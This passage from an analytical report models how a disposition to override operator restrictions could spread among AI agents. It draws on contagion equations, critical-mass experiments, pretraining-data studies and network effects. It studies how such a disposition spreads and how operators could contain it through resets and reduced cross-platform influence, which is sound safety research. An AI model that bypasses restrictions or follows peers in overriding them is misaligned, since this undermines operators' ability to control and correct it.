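Family trees may be less separate than this suggests, because AI systems publish text and all developers can train on it. A post by an overriding agent could enter a web archive and, months later, the pretraining data of a rival's model. To include this, we can let the mutation probability rise with P, the share of published AI text that comes from overriding models:

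m = m₀ + c·P

Here m₀ is the mutation probability without any such text, and c measures how strongly the text influences new models. The expected gain from feedback is c·P·(1 − p), which, like recruitment in the ideology model, multiplies adherents' influence by the share still open to it. If P equals p and m₀ is zero, overriding spreads from small numbers when h + c exceeds 1. With h at 0.8, c would have to exceed 0.2. This means that if overriding models wrote all the AI text on the web, more than one in five models with a deferring parent would have to pick up the disposition from it.

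AI models have plenty of AI-written text from which to pick up values and norms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of web pages in a large public archive contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was lowest, at 11.6 percent, on the sites with the most important links from other sites. But most of these pages presumably aren't about how AI systems should behave, and the experiments on number sequences suggest that hidden signals pass only weakly between unrelated models.

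Text that describes AI behaviour has a better chance of spreading values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several versions of a fairly small model and tested each on thousands of scenarios that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had added documents about AI systems in situations similar to some of these scenarios, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. They used the remaining scenarios, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect would generalise.

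| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about AI behaving well had a large effect on these models that carried over to new scenarios, while stories about AI behaving badly had a small effect that didn't. Taken at face value, this would give deference a much larger c than overriding. After further training to make the models safe and helpful, the version trained with good stories still did better than the ordinary one, and so did the version trained with bad stories. However, adding bad stories only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in misalignment.

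The form of the text may matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses generated from the same content did, even across models. A forum where agents answer each other's questions might therefore influence later models more than articles would, though nobody has tested this.

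The strongest evidence against a large feedback effect is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used a more capable model and Tice and colleagues' documents. After pretraining, one version of the model trained on the aligned stories, one on the misaligned stories and one on neither, and then all three trained on reasoning tasks. The expected differences appeared on Tice and colleagues' scenarios but were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned stories scored about the same on most tests, and all three versions had similar average scores when working as agents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training and used only one kind of document, so other text might have more effect. But for agents like those on the forum, there is so far little evidence that published text would spread overriding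 from one developer's models to another's.

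## How many others it takes: adoption curves and critical mass

The two-ideology equations assume simple contagion, in which each contact has an independent chance of converting someone, so one contact can be enough. In complex contagion, adoption needs reinforcement from several contacts. For example, an AI agent might ignore one agent that bypasses a restriction but follow when most of the agents it works with do.

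The adoption curve distinguishes simple from complex contagion. It shows how the probability that an agent adopts a behaviour depends on the number or share of its contacts that have already adopted it. Under simple contagion, the first contact to adopt raises that probability at least as much as any later one. Under complex contagion, the curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

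### One population, two outcomes

A small calculation shows why the shape matters. Take the version of the model in which every agent either defers or overrides, and let v be the overriding share. Operators reset overriding agents at a rate of 0.5 a day, so each one overrides for two days on average. With simple contagion and a conversion rate of 1 a day, the equation is

v′ = v·(1 − v) − 0.5·v

Here R0 is 2, so overriding grows from any starting share, however small, and settles at 50 percent.

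Now suppose instead that each deferring agent reconsiders its behaviour once a day and switches with probability

f(v) = v² / (v² + 0.25)

This curve is S-shaped. The probability is about 4 percent when a tenth of agents override, 50 percent when half do and 80 percent when all do. In a mean-field equation, every agent responds to the average of the whole population, which gives

v′ = (1 − v)·f(v) − 0.5·v

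Overriding neither grows nor shrinks when v is zero. Setting v′ to zero and dividing by v leaves 1.5v² − v + 0.125 = 0, so it also balances at v = 1/6 and v = 1/2. The table shows what happens at and around these points, in percent of the population per day:

| Overriding share | New converts | Resets | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| 16.7% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 18.5 | 15.0 | +3.5 |
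| 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 19.9 | 35.0 | −15.1 |

The balance at one sixth is unstable. If fewer agents than that override, overriding dies out, and if more do, it grows to 50 percent, the same level as under simple contagion. If 30 percent of agents override and the developer resets half of them at once, the share drops to 15 percent, just under the threshold, and overriding disappears.

The S-shaped curve also makes the reproduction number, R0, misleading. A single overriding agent among 999 deferring ones would convert about 0.008 others before its reset, so R0 is close to zero. A developer who tested the population with one such agent would conclude that overriding could not spread, even though the same population would sustain it at 50 percent once enough agents had adopted it.

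### Measured curves

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured adoption curves directly. They showed a small language model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted it, and asked it to adopt or decline the forecast. The remaining peers had expressed no view. The curves were S-shaped, and the paper describes each by its threshold, the number of accepting peers at which the model is as likely to adopt as to decline.

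The threshold depended on how plausible the claim was, who endorsed it and what persona the agent had. A plausible forecast needed three peers if they were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. A credulous agent accepted even implausible forecasts after one peer endorsed them, while agents with hardened or sceptical personas never accepted any, even when all ten peers endorsed them. The effects of these factors were mostly additive, so an expert source could compensate for an implausible claim. A forecast of 22°C also needed many more endorsements if the prompt had said that a heat wave or a cold snap was under way, which made 22°C less likely.

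The pattern also appeared with a second model and with forecasts of commuting times. The model needed 3.3 peers to accept a forecast of 35 minutes and 7.1 to accept one of six hours.

The standard persona in these tests weakens this evidence for complex contagion because it describes the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. The S-shape may partly reflect the model following this threshold rule. But Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, also found S-shaped curves with a prompt that only asked the model to take its peers' answers into account.

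The same model can need one contact or several before it shares a message, depending on the message. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) instructed a small model to maximise engagement on social media and asked whether it would share four political posts. One contact was usually enough for a post supporting gun rights, which the model shared 82 percent of the time when one of the three accounts it followed had shared it. The other three posts, about migration and the police, needed reinforcement from more accounts, as the model shared them at most 23 percent of the time after one contact.

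Their agents also got another chance to share each time one more contact had shared, so the curve for a single decision understates how likely an agent is to share overall. For example, if an agent's chance of sharing at each decision is 10 percent after one contact has shared, 30 percent after two and 60 percent after three, its chance of having shared by the end of the third decision is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75 percent.

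Baumann and Starnini also found that the fraction of an agent's contacts that shared a post isn't enough to predict whether the agent will share it. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 almost never shared a post, but an agent with 20 out of 100 did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A curve measured with ten peers may therefore be wrong for an agent that reads a hundred posts.

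Group size matters in another way when agents choose between two meaningless options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent the current choice of every other agent. If one option leads its rival by m, the difference between their shares, nearly all the models they tested choose it with a probability close to

½·[1 + tanh(F·m)]

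Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and F, the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If all agents reconsider, the expected lead goes from m to tanh(F·m). A small lead grows only if F is above 1. With an F of 2, a lead of 10 points grows to about 20, and the option that is ahead tends to win. With an F of 0.5, the same lead shrinks to about 5, and the group stays divided.

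For most models, F fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agents running on Llama 3 70B could reliably agree in groups of up to about 30, and agents running on GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. A population can therefore lose both of its stable outcomes as it grows, even when every agent runs on the same model.

### A consensus that outlasts its support

Banerjee and Moghaddas also placed 30 agents on a network, made some of them believers at the start and let the claim spread. Forecasts of short commutes always took over, and forecasts of absurdly long ones never did. Between these extremes, at around four hours, runs with the same setup ended with either many believers or few. In a population this small, chance can decide whether enough agents adopt a claim early for it to spread further.

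To find out whether a consensus would last, they measured a second curve, the probability that an agent that already accepted the claim would keep it. They then gradually raised the share of permanent believers and lowered it again. Once all the agents had adopted the claim, they kept it even when no permanent believers were left. This is called hysteresis, which means that the state of the population depends on its history as well as on the current pressure. The difference between raising and lowering the share was largest for implausible claims, which needed the most pressure to establish but lasted just as well as the others.

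The worked example behaves similarly. If overriding has settled at 50 percent, operators can end it by raising the reset rate from 0.5 to above about 0.62 a day. Once overriding has stopped, they can lower the rate back to 0.5, and it won't spread again unless at least a sixth of the agents start overriding. So operators who act late need a stronger intervention than would have prevented the spread.

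Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. In their experiment, the consensus persisted without support, but no agent argued against it. An agent whose peers all believe something, and who hears no objection, has little reason to change its mind. How many opponents it would take to overturn the consensus is still unknown, as is whether two competing claims would behave the same way. The experiment also used populations of 30 agents and two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The claims were about tomorrow's weather and traffic, so they had no moral content, and the models couldn't check them against what they knew.

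### Alarm spreads without a threshold

Some things spread among AI agents without needing reinforcement. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated 24 agents evacuating a building, one of them panicking. A language model assessed what each agent could see and hear of its neighbours, such as fearful faces or screams, and updated that agent's emotional state. On average over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5 to 47 percent within 20 seconds, then fell as the agents reached safety and levelled off at 22 percent.

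Durupinar fitted epidemic models to this average. The SIS model was typically off by 7.6 percentage points. The SIR model was off by 12.8 points because it assumes permanent immunity, so it could not reproduce the persistent alarm. Neither model fit both the early peak and the later plateau with one set of rates.

To test for a critical mass, Durupinar then replaced the SIS transmission term with one proportional to v^h·(1 − v), where v is now the alarmed share. An h of 1 gives simple contagion, and an h above 1 makes transmission rise faster than the number of alarmed agents. The best-fitting h was close to 1, and adding h did not improve the fit. This supports the ideology model's proportional rule.

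But the average could hide a threshold. In individual runs, the final alarmed share ranged from 0 to 76 percent. If alarm took hold in some runs and died out in others, as it would in a population with two stable outcomes, the average across runs could still follow a smooth SIS curve. A better test would be to compare the runs that started with slightly more alarm with those that started with slightly less.

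It is also plausible that alarm spreads by simple contagion because one screaming neighbour is strong evidence of danger and further screams add little. Something similar may explain why a single convert persuaded about half of the agents it met in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, although the researchers never varied the number of persuaders. On the forum, a note with a working method for getting round a restriction could spread by simple contagion, because a reader can try the method. A note whose only argument is that other agents override has little force until many of them do, so the same disposition could spread through such notes by complex contagion.

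### The naming game

The best evidence on critical mass among AI agents comes from the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it with letters of the alphabet. Each agent in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five rounds. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a population or reward them for agreement across the whole group. The groups still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

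When agents running Llama 3.1 70B could choose only between the letters Q and M, they picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first round, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet the groups favoured M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and they traced it to how the model responded to particular histories. An agent nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, agents that had started with M returned to M 85 percent of the time, while those that had started with Q returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. This made agents more likely to pick M overall by the third round, and each M made further matches on M more likely.

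The two-ideology model's rates should, in principle, be measurable on individual agents, but the advantage of M appears only in agents that have already interacted. A developer who only asked new agents which letter they preferred would find no difference and predict an even contest.

Ashery and Baronchelli's group then studied population size in the word-choice experiments mentioned earlier. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for each of the 1,365 histories an agent could have in memory. This let them simulate very large populations without running the model again. The words came from pairs that researchers use to test models for social bias, such as "straight" and "gay".

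In small populations, an early run of chance matches can establish either word. As the population grows, these accidents average out and the strong word (the one the agents' responses favour) wins more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", "African" won 63 percent of runs in the smallest population shown and every run in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Some populations reversed the preference of a single agent, but only above a certain size. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

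A mean-field analysis shows that both mechanisms by which a minority displaces a majority can occur in these populations. For some combinations of model and words, agreement on the weak word is unstable, so a small group using the strong word grows and takes over, as an ideology with better rates would. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and the starting shares decide which word wins. A few Llama populations never agreed once they were large. A test with 24 agents can therefore mispredict what happens with 10,000, even if the agents, words and rules stay the same.

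### The critical mass for a convention

To measure critical mass, Ashery and colleagues started with populations that had agreed on a letter and added committed agents that always used the other one. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2 percent on Llama 3 70B to 67 percent on Llama 2 70B. On Llama 3.1, populations that had agreed on the weak letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In experiments on human groups, the share was about 25 percent.

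The extreme values are rough. The Llama 3 population had 48 agents, so one agent was 2 percent, the smallest share Ashery and colleagues could have detected. For most models they also counted a takeover only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller committed group might have succeeded later.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, repeated the measurement with 10,000 simulated agents and eleven pairs of words. For well-mixed populations, in which any two agents can meet, the median critical masses were:

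| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

These medians exclude cases in which the established word collapsed by itself. The figures also change when agents can meet only their neighbours on a network.

The critical mass for AI agents depends on the model and on which convention is being overturned. With Llama 3.1, overturning the strong word took more than a hundred times as many committed agents as overturning the weak one, while with Phi-4 the two were almost equally hard to overturn. To protect an established convention, a developer would need to know whether the model's own responses favour it or the alternative. If they favour the alternative, counting hostile agents is of little use, because one or two dozen in a population of 10,000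 could be enough to overturn the convention.

### From names to values

Some of the words in these experiments concern race, gender and sexuality, but choosing between them is still a matter of convention. Ashery and colleagues list more realistic conventions about sensitive social norms as future work.

An agent that switches names is rewarded for matching its partner. An agent that starts to override gets no such reward, and it also goes against its training. Both differences should move the adoption curve to the right, so that an agent needs more overriding contacts to be equally likely to switch. Suppose that in the worked example an agent reaches a 50 percent chance of switching only when 60 percent of the others override, instead of 50 percent. The quadratic equation then has no solution, so overriding dies out from every starting share. Because a modest change in the curve can remove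 the threshold, a critical mass measured on names can't simply be scaled up to estimate one for overriding.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert come closer to measuring values. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question about green energy, and then how many of its ten peers disagreed. The questions ranged from what the model values to what it intends to do. This is the share of disagreeing peers at which it changed its answer half the time:

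| Question about | From yes to no | From no to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that values are hard to give up but easy to adopt, while attitudes are easy to give up but hard to adopt. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. One question about values asks whether the model values the benefits of green energy for society, and most models would probably say yes without any peers. One about attitudes asks whether the model's positive feeling is due to the financial benefits, and a model might well say no. If so, the table shows that peers can more easily push a model towards the answer its training favours than away from it. Peers would then find it easier to restore deference in a model trained to defer than to remove it.

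The share of peers that must disagree before a model changes its answer depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only 40 to 50 percent of its peers disagreed. In both cases, the researchers assigned the model's earlier answer in one line of the prompt, so it was not a long-held position, and they recorded only the model's next response.

An agent may also go along with a group in public without changing its view. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them a private objection to the policy, said that they wanted to fit in, and suggested that most others supported it. Between 64 and 94 percent of these objectors, depending on the model, did not voice opposition. When YS removed the statements about fitting in and majority support, the figure was still 52 to 92 percent.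 *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public.

A contagion model that classified agents by their public statements would put these silent objectors in the wrong compartment. Its estimate of their exit rate would also be wrong, since an agent that conforms only in front of others can return to its own view as soon as it works alone.

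YS also had one speaker openly criticise the policy. This started a wave of open opposition in at most 26 percent of discussions for seven of the eight models, and in 48 percent for GPT-4o. YS suggests that simulated societies may therefore be more stable than human ones. But a single critic in a group of 20 is only about 5 percent of the group, and this one spoke only once, whereas committed agents in the naming game repeat their choice in every round. A low success rate is consistent with most of the measured critical masses.

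None of these experiments measured how agents trained to hold a value act when other agents violate it. Researchers could give a deferring agent a real task with a restriction in the way, vary how many of ten other agents it is shown to have overridden the restriction, from none to all, and record what it does. Testing the same agent alone afterwards would show whether it had adopted the disposition to override restrictions or only followed the group. The two results would replace the adoption curve and exit rate assumed in the worked example.

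## Homogeneous mixing and who actually meets whom

In most of the naming-game experiments, any agent could meet any other. The two-ideology equations make the same assumption. Their product s·u multiplies the uncommitted share by the chance of meeting an adherent, which Segovia-Martin and Rivero set equal to the adherents' share of the whole population. This is right if everyone has the same number of contacts, draws them at random from the whole population, and doesn't keep meeting the same few. Segovia-Martin left the effect of other contact patterns to future research.

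The three platforms in the opening example meet none of these conditions. An agent on the software service might work for one customer all day, while an agent on the forum reads hundreds of posts, many of them by the same accounts.

### Whom deployed agents meet

Most deployed agents seem to deal only with people. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers about agents in use or in trials. Of 67 systems, 92.5 percent mainly served people, and the rest served other software, which was not necessarily another agent. About two thirds took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These figures are a year old, and the researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, so the current share could differ.

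Most agents that work with other agents belong to a team inside one company. Since 2025, the Agent2Agent protocol has given agents from different makers a common message format. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that six of the 30 agents it covered supported the protocol, all of them platforms for businesses. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol to other developers but says that few use it and that even advanced teams of agents still run on a single machine. Eon, a cloud data company, uses it to connect an assistant to specialist agents that the company also built, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.

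The best evidence on contact between different companies' agents comes from *We Have All the Cards* (2026), which probed 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards, public files that describe an agent and how to reach it. It found 310, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The search could not detect agents inside company networks, and a card shows only that other agents could contact the agent it describes, not that any do.

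Other counts are much larger, but they don't measure how often agents have a chance to persuade each other. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 11.64 million automatic payments between programs in 30 days on one blockchain, but a small payment for a service leaves little room for persuasion. Registrations are also a poor guide, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classed only 0.9 percent of the agents in a public registry as genuinely active. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms on websites grew almost eightyfold in a year, but this counts visits to websites rather than meetings between agents.

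Two agents can still meet through a website if one reads what the other has written, but only a small part of their activity looks like this. In August 2026, HUMAN Security classed 2.2 percent of agents' web activity as content engagement, which presumably includes posting and commenting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that even on Moltbook, where agents post for each other, the median account replied to only one other account, while a few replied to a great many.

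Some agents can also reach each other without anyone planning it. Wu and colleagues showed that two test runs meant to be separate could exchange text over a shared network when started with a popular tool's default settings.

Suppose 90 percent of agents meet only their users, and each of the other 10 percent has ten meetings a day with others in that group. A deferring agent has a one in five chance of converting each time it meets an overriding one, and operators reset overriding agents after a day on average. Among the connected agents, R0 is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so overriding agents settle at half of that group, or 5 percent of all agents.

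Assuming homogeneous mixing would mean using the population average of one meeting a day, which gives an R0 of 0.2 and the wrong prediction that overriding will die out. Applying the R0 of 2 measured on the forum to every agent would overestimate the number of overriding agents tenfold.

### Hubs and the critical mass

Passaro and colleagues tested how contact patterns affect the naming game. They used recorded responses from four models, the same models behind the well-mixed critical masses given earlier, to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four networks. In the first, every agent could meet every other. In the second, the number of contacts varied widely. With 10,000 agents, about half had four or five contacts, while 2.5 percent were hubs with 36 to 100. In the third, agents had nearly equal numbers of contacts, with an average of 4.8. In the fourth, every agent had exactly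 four.

They then added committed agents to populations of 10,000 that had already agreed on a word. The critical mass depended heavily on where those agents sat. These are the medians across all models and words:

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

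Almost all of this difference disappears if we count encounters instead of agents. The exact median for the best-connected agents on the uneven network was 2.6 percent. These agents have more than six times as many contacts as the average agent, so they account for about 16 percent of all encounters. The least-connected 35 percent account for only about 17 percent of encounters, and a random 16 percent of agents account for 16 percent. On the nearly even network, the same calculation gives about 13 percent for all three positions.

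The critical mass therefore seems to be the share of what agents hear that comes from committed agents, whose number matters only through its effect on that share. Because the calculation uses medians, it may fit individual models and words less well. But it suggests a simple correction to the equations, weighting each agent by its number of contacts. On the forum, a developer should measure the fraction of the posts agents read that come from overriding accounts, which could be 16 percent even if those accounts are only 3 percent of the total.

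This correction doesn't cover the effect of meeting the same partners again and again. On the network where every agent has four contacts, all agents count equally, so weighting changes nothing. Yet the critical mass for randomly placed agents often differs from the well-mixed value:

| Model | Word to overturn | Well-mixed | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 12.8% |
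| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A likely reason for the lower values is that chance exposes some agents to the new word far more than others. If 10 percent of agents are committed and everyone mixes, each agent hears the new word from them in about a tenth of its encounters. If each agent instead has four fixed contacts, about 5 percent of agents have at least two committed contacts and hear the new word in half or more of their encounters. With an S-shaped adoption curve, those agents may switch and then help convert their other contacts. The Llama results show that fixed contacts can also protect the established word, so a developer can't know in advance whether the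 well-mixed figure is too high or too low.

Fixed contacts also slow agreement. With four contacts each, populations running QwQ took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as well-mixed ones, depending on the words. With 16 contacts they never took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was at most 5 percent. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also agreed faster as contacts increased, while Llama followed no consistent pattern. Homogeneous mixing can therefore be a reasonable approximation for the speed of agreement when each agent regularly meets a few dozen others.

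The ideology model is mainly about which side wins, and the assumption of homogeneous mixing did better on that question. Passaro and colleagues found 42 combinations of model and words for which every run ended in agreement, and in 40 of them the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every well-mixed run, but "he" won 95 percent of runs when each agent had four contacts. This reversal became more consistent as the population grew, so chance in small populations doesn't explain it.

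Whether agents agree at all can depend on their contact patterns. Well-mixed populations of Llama agents never settled on either "old" or "young", but populations on the two more even networks always did. Agreement disappeared when the researchers gave every agent new contacts before each encounter. Repeated meetings between the same agents must therefore have produced the agreement, and no set of rates in a well-mixed model could reproduce it.

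### The same share of a different number

Passaro and colleagues changed whom the agents met but assumed that an agent with a hundred contacts responds to each encounter the same way as one with four. Baumann and Starnini showed that this assumption can fail when agents see all their contacts' choices at once. Their agents were far more likely to share a post when 20 of 100 contacts had shared it than when 2 of 10 had. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30 percent of their contacts had shared it, while agents with 152 contacts reached that point at about 10 percent.

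To see whether this matters for forecasting, they let each post spread among 1,000 agents on three networks and compared the results with several predictions. One prediction used a single adoption curve, averaged over the numbers of contacts found in the network. On the network with hubs, it implied that a post could reach most agents from a tiny group of initial sharers. In the actual runs, 6 to 15 percent of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population.

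The average was so far off because it gave every number of contacts equal weight. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 percent of that population but 94 percent of the weight in the average, and a smaller share of their contacts was enough to persuade them. Weighting the curve by how many agents had each number of contacts still left an average error of at least 3 percentage points on every network and for every post.

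The error could also go the other way. On the sparsest network, the post supporting gun rights spread from 1.6 percent of agents to about 73 percent, which the averaged curve did not predict at all. Most agents there had only a few contacts, and one contact sharing this post was often enough for it to spread to them. The averaged curve did not reflect this because it included many agents with more contacts who responded differently. Since the direction of the error depends on the post, no fixed correction can remove it.

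A curve measured in one large group did no better. When the researchers applied it to the share of contacts, every post spread everywhere from even the smallest start, but when they applied it to the number of contacts, hardly any post spread. The same problem may affect other measurements in which every agent sees every other, such as those by De Marzo and colleagues.

When Baumann and Starnini instead used the curve measured for each number of contacts, they predicted the spread well, including how many initial sharers each post needed. Only the post about defunding the police and, to a lesser extent, one about migration spread slightly earlier than predicted. The predictions were accurate partly because the experiment gave the agents no memory and showed them only the post and the two numbers. Predicting the spread among agents that remember earlier posts or trust some contacts more than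 others would require further measurements.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The researchers queried the model 200 times for every combination of contacts and sharing contacts, or more than two million times per post. That is feasible for a small model giving one-word answers. Measuring overriding would require each query to be a whole task with a restriction in the way, so a developer could test only a few combinations, for example at 5, 20 and 100 contacts.

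### Two platforms that sustain each other

Contact also differs between platforms. An overriding agent on the software service might convert many agents there and few on the marketplace, so no single count of its converts gives R0. Epidemiologists have the same problem when groups differ in susceptibility. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that they handle it with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases one case in each group causes in its own group and in each of the others.

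For two platforms, the matrix might look like this:

| | Per overriding agent on the software service | Per overriding agent on the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| New overriding agents on the software service | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New overriding agents on the marketplace | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each entry is a rate multiplied by a duration. If an agent on the software service converts 0.4 other agents there per day and operators reset it after two days, the entry is 0.8.

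Without contact between the platforms, overriding would die out on both, because 0.8 and 0.5 are below 1. A hundred overriding agents on the software service would convert 80 others, who would convert 64, and so on. With contact, the numbers develop differently:

| Generation | Software service | Marketplace | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 20% |
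| 2 | 80 | 52 | 132 | 10% |
| 3 | 85 | 58 | 143 | 8% |

The growth per generation soon settles at about 8 percent, so R0 is about 1.08. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, define R0 for several groups as this long-run growth factor, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For two groups they give the formula

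R0 = ½·[T + √(T² − 4D)]

T is the sum of the two within-platform values, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. D is their product minus the product of the two cross-platform values, 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.24. The square root of T² − 4D is about 0.85, so R0 is (1.3 + 0.85)/2, or about 1.08.

If different companies run the two platforms, each could test its own agents, correctly measure a value below 1, and wrongly conclude that overriding can't persist. The companies could stop the spread without changing any agent's behaviour by reducing the influence between platforms. R0 falls below 1 when the product of the two cross-platform values is less than (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. Halving the influence in one direction would be enough, because it lowers the product from 0.16 to 0.08.

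The groups in the matrix can also be AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a row of zeros for the ideas tested in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains of encounters, because no agent there could convert it.

Diekmann and colleagues point out that a high R0 doesn't necessarily mean fast growth. R0 measures growth per generation, and a generation might last an hour on a forum or months if the disposition has to pass through training data. Like a single R0, the matrix describes only what happens while adopters are rare, so it is misleading for a disposition with an S-shaped adoption curve.

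### The borders in the ideology model

The same mathematics applies to the two countries in the ideology model. If adherents of A recruit at 0.02 a year in each country and leave at 0.026, each adherent recruits 0.02/0.026 = 0.77 compatriots while almost everyone is uncommitted, so A would die out in either country alone. But each adherent also recruits about 0.75 people abroad, which raises R0 to 1.52, and A survives in both countries.

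The foreign contribution is this large because Segovia-Martin and Rivero reduce cross-border recruitment only by multiplying it by (1 − β_A), which is 0.98 here. A foreign adherent is therefore almost as influential as a domestic one, and the two countries behave almost like a single well-mixed population. The model has no parameter for how often people meet across the border. Lowering b_A, the foreign adherents' recruitment rate, would also weaken them in their own country.

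Assuming homogeneous mixing is a serious limitation for AI platforms, since the scarcity of public Agent Cards suggests that agents of different companies rarely meet. A simple fix is to use a separate rate for influence within each platform and from each platform to each of the others. Modeling how overriding spreads across three platforms then takes nine rates, six of them for influence between platforms. These rates apply while overriding is rare and nearly all agents defer. Finding out whether deference could return to platforms where overriding has taken over requires a second set of rates, measured under those conditions.

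### Which contacts can be measured

A company that runs a platform can obtain much of this information itself. It can use its logs to find how many other agents each agent meets, how often it meets the same ones, and which posts it has read. It can also run experiments on its own models to measure adoption curves for a few different numbers of contacts. With these data, the company could use weighting to correct for unequal numbers of contacts and a matrix to correct for separate groups. Where agents keep meeting the same partners, it would have to simulate the actual network.

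Influence between companies is much harder to measure. A forum's operator can see which agents read a post but not what they do afterwards on another company's marketplace, while the marketplace's operator can see only what they do there. No public dataset appears to connect the two records. The available figures count contact points, payments or website visits, but don't record which agents read which other agents' text on different companies' platforms.

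Companies may not know which of their users are agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented practice of AI disclosure for 21 of its 30 agents, and six identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary browser would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that systems tested with people may increasingly face other agents instead. Some contacts that Pan and colleagues' respondents would count as human could therefore be between agents already, or could be soon.

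Contact patterns also change. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable centres in Moltbook's daily networks, so a list of hubs to protect might soon be out of date. Agents can also change their contacts in response to the spreading disposition, as when a convert in Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding team called for cutting off the one agent that resisted. Both the weights and the matrix would then change as overriding became more common, and measuring them beforehand would not show how.

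## Constant population and the effect of releases, updates and resets

An agent can influence others only while it exists, and many AI agents exist for minutes. In Segovia-Martin and Rivero's model, voters stay for 62.5 years on average, and an uncommitted newcomer replaces each one who leaves. Vitanov, Ausloos and Rotundo (2018) similarly assume in *Discrete Model of Ideological Struggle Accounting for Migration* that every child starts as a non-believer, whatever its parents believe.

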